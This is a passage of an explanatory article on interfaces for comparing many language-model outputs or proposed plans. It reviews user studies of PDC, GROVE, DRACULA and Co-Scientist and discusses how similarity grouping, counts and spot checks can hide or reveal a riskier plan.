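PDC also groups a sentence with its opposite. The instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug differ in one word out of eleven, so their overlap is 0.91 and they match wherever they occur. This is less dangerous than showing only one representative, because the reader can still see both. In the interleaved display, ten words of the second instruction turn gray and only "Administer" stays dark. But the display compares words by position. Putting "Do not" in front of "Keep the old server for thirty days" shifts every later word by two places, so nothing turns gray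 and the change is harder to spot.

### What users could do with these displays

Gero and colleagues had 24 graduate students use both the new displays and an ordinary list with collapsible sections. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails. The interface did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, probably because nine short emails are easy to read in full.

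In the other task, the students compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and listed the differences between the models. They found significantly more differences with the new displays and strongly preferred them, but rated the mental effort about the same. They also worked longer with the new displays (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8), and students who worked longer found more differences. Some of the gain may come from the displays keeping people working longer. Grid PDC was the most popular display, and unique words was the least popular.

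One student said the colors saved time because, when a sentence was highlighted like an earlier one, "I didn't read the sentence completely." Skimming like this is harmless when the sentences agree, but a manager who does it could miss that the backup "must" be verified in one plan and "should" be verified in another.

In eight further case studies, people brought their own work. A journalist found that a prompt failed once in 50 responses, which mattered because a single bad output would have broken the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, reading 10 responses gives an 18 percent chance of seeing a failure, and reading 50 gives a 64 percent chance. Someone looking for business ideas scanned 50 at a time and then focused on one theme. An academic writer assembled a better outline from the best sentences of several responses. Some participants had already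 wanted to read many responses together but had never had a suitable interface.

In the case closest to choosing a plan, a participant with a legal task used grid PDC to compare sentences that were nearly the same except for their adjectives, because one adjective can change whether two trademarks are confusingly similar. She found the interleaved display less useful because she needed to read each sentence in context. She also didn't want more than 20 responses at once. The displays failed on poems and stories that had too little wording in common to highlight. These sessions had no comparison group, so they show what the displays make possible but not how often they help.

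### Graphs, lists and checklists

A more compressed display does not necessarily help with details. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, built GROVE, which merges matching words from many outputs into one graph. Each output is a path through the graph, and words that occur in more outputs appear larger. They compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments:

| Task | People who finished with both displays | More accurate display |
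|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Graph, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs, such as which name is most common | 26 | List, by 6 points |
| Compare outputs from two prompts in detail | 40 | List, by 10 points |

Choosing a plan depends on details, so the second and third results seem more relevant than the first. About 80 percent of participants liked the idea of combining the graph and the list, but the experiments didn't test the combination. The graph also merges words whose embeddings are close (the default threshold is 0.5), so it could put two words with opposite effects in one node.

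*LLMartini* (2025) describes an interface that highlights text by meaning to help people compare and combine the outputs of several models. In its user study, people finished faster, used less mental effort and were more satisfied than with conventional methods. However, combining passages is a different task from choosing one plan to carry out.

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to choosing among proposed actions. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers gave questions to an agent that writes reports from scientific papers. Before writing, the agent proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and a language model removed duplicates. Participants ticked the actions they wanted on a checklist grouped by category, which produced 8,103 decisions. They all used the same kind of checklist, so we can't tell from the data whether another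 display would have led to better choices.

It is hard to predict what someone will want, even from their own past choices. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their earlier questions. Balepur and colleagues measured how well the new choices predicted the old ones using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected actions, where random guessing gives about 0.5. The researchers scored 0.672 against their own earlier choices, and GPT-5, given each person's past selections, scored 0.664. Some changes had clear reasons. For example, one person first asked for definitions because the report was for other readers, then rejected them when they were the only reader. A program that hides an option because the user has never wanted it will sometimes be wrong, which is a reason to keep hidden options easy to find.

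### Co-Scientist's similarity graph

Google's Co-Scientist uses similarity mainly to organize hypotheses before a scientist sees them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooperating agents, built on Gemini models, that propose and criticize hypotheses for a research goal. The Proximity agent builds a graph of how similar the hypotheses are, given that goal. The system uses the graph to cluster related hypotheses, remove duplicates and offer varied ideas.

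The graph also influences the ranking. A language model judges hypotheses in pairs, and each hypothesis has an Elo rating that starts at 1200, rises with a win and falls with a loss. Similar hypotheses are more likely to be paired. This seems sensible, because comparing two variants directly gives the judge a reason to consider their small differences.

The scientist receives a final ranked list of hypotheses and an overview that arranges the best ones into research directions, with suggested experiments. In the work on acute myeloid leukemia, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug candidates and picked from those. Another agent creates variants of the leading hypotheses without replacing the originals, so one strong idea can take several places in the list unless deduplication catches the variants.

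Gottweis and colleagues report a strong correlation between the Proximity agent's similarity scores and differences in quality between hypotheses. This supports using similarity to explore a large pool, but two similar hypotheses can still differ greatly in quality. A hypothesis's quality score also doesn't measure a plan's risk.

### Which plan stands for its group

The user studies compared whole interfaces and didn't vary which member represents a group, so advice on choosing that member rests on reasoning. One option is to show two members, but the program has to pick the second one well. In the file-server example, P1 represents a group that also contains its paraphrase P2 and the riskier P3. P2 is the farthest from P1 by cosine distance, so a program that shows the most distant member still hides P3. Choosing the second member by its answers to questions such as "Can it be undone?"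 would show P3.

A designer could also have a language model summarize the group, but the summary may describe a plan that no sample contained. GROVE's merged graph has the same weakness, because a reader could follow the start of one output into the end of another. Reif and colleagues therefore draw each real output as one continuous line.

The risk is greater when someone assembles a plan from parts, as the academic writer did with an outline, so an assembled plan needs the same checks as a new one. Suppose one plan stops a database, copies it and starts the copy. Another copies the database while it is running, then transfers the changes made during the copying. If someone combines the live copy from the second plan with the start step from the first and leaves out the transfer, the new database will lack those changes.

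### Group sizes

People may take agreement among outputs as proof that the outputs are right. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people one GPT-4 response to a question, ten responses, and ten with PDC highlighting. Ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly across the three conditions, but a study this small could easily miss an effect. In the interviews, some participants treated consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said they would not check Google if the main answer was always the same.

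One of the questions, about which of three girls has an elder brother, shows why that is risky. Keira is the oldest in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, both have brothers, and Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses printed in the paper begin by naming Keira. An "8 of 10" label beside Keira's name would have made the wrong answer look well supported.

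Swoopes and colleagues displayed responses without counts, so their study is only indirect evidence about showing a number. Readers can still see what is common without a count, because GROVE enlarges common words and the interleaved display gives common sentences more lines. For plans, the count is still useful for showing how many are hidden. It may be safer to write "8 similar plans not shown" than "9 plans agree", and to order the groups by cost or reversibility instead of size, but both suggestions need testing.

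### Differences within a group and single outliers

Marking differences inside a group shows the reader what the program judged minor, in case the reader disagrees. The trademark example supports this, but no measurement in these studies shows that marking improves decisions about plans. Matching colors can encourage people to skip text, so highlighting what changes seems better than highlighting what stays the same. The interface could list the varying details first, such as "archive kept for 30 days in ten plans, 3 days in two", and link to each full plan for context.

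An interface can also arrange the options by the attributes that matter. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier system, Luminate, which has a model generate outputs along key dimensions and then displays them along those dimensions. If the axes were cost and reversibility, a cheap plan that can't be undone would appear in a different place from a more expensive one that can, even if their wording was similar.

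The interface should show outliers separately. PDC keeps a sentence that matches no other as a group of one, while GROVE has a slider that fades rare words to make the common pattern clearer. Researchers interviewed by Reif and colleagues considered outliers rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety. An unusual plan may be the only one that includes a backup, or it may be nonsense. The interface could list such plans under "proposed once" and remove one only for a stated reason, such as garbled text. The list may be long because it will also contain paraphrases that the program failed to match.

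### Spot checks

A reader can check a group by opening a few members at random. Suppose, as with the database plans earlier, that 2 plans in a group of 12 differ from the rest in risk. If the reader opens 3 plans, 120 of the 220 possible selections include neither of the two, so the check finds at least one of them 45 percent of the time.

| Plans read, out of 12 | Chance of finding at least one if 2 differ | Chance if only 1 differs |
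|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 45% | 25% |
| 6 | 77% | 50% |
| 9 | 95% | 75% |

The larger the group, the smaller the share of it that needs to be read. If a sixth of the plans in a group differ, a random sample of 17 has at least a 95 percent chance of including one of them, whatever the group's size. But a sample that small will usually miss a single dangerous plan in a large group.

These figures assume that the reader recognizes the difference when they see it. If the reader misses it in one plan out of five, the 45 percent falls to 37 percent.

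If a reader checks three plans from a group of 12 and they look alike, that is only weak evidence that the rest are alike too. Suppose half of all such groups are uniform and the other half contain two riskier plans. Seeing three similar plans lowers the chance that the group contains the riskier two only from 50 to 35 percent. It makes more sense to have a language model compare all 66 pairs and have the reader check the pairs it marks as doubtful, plus a few random ones to catch what the model misses.
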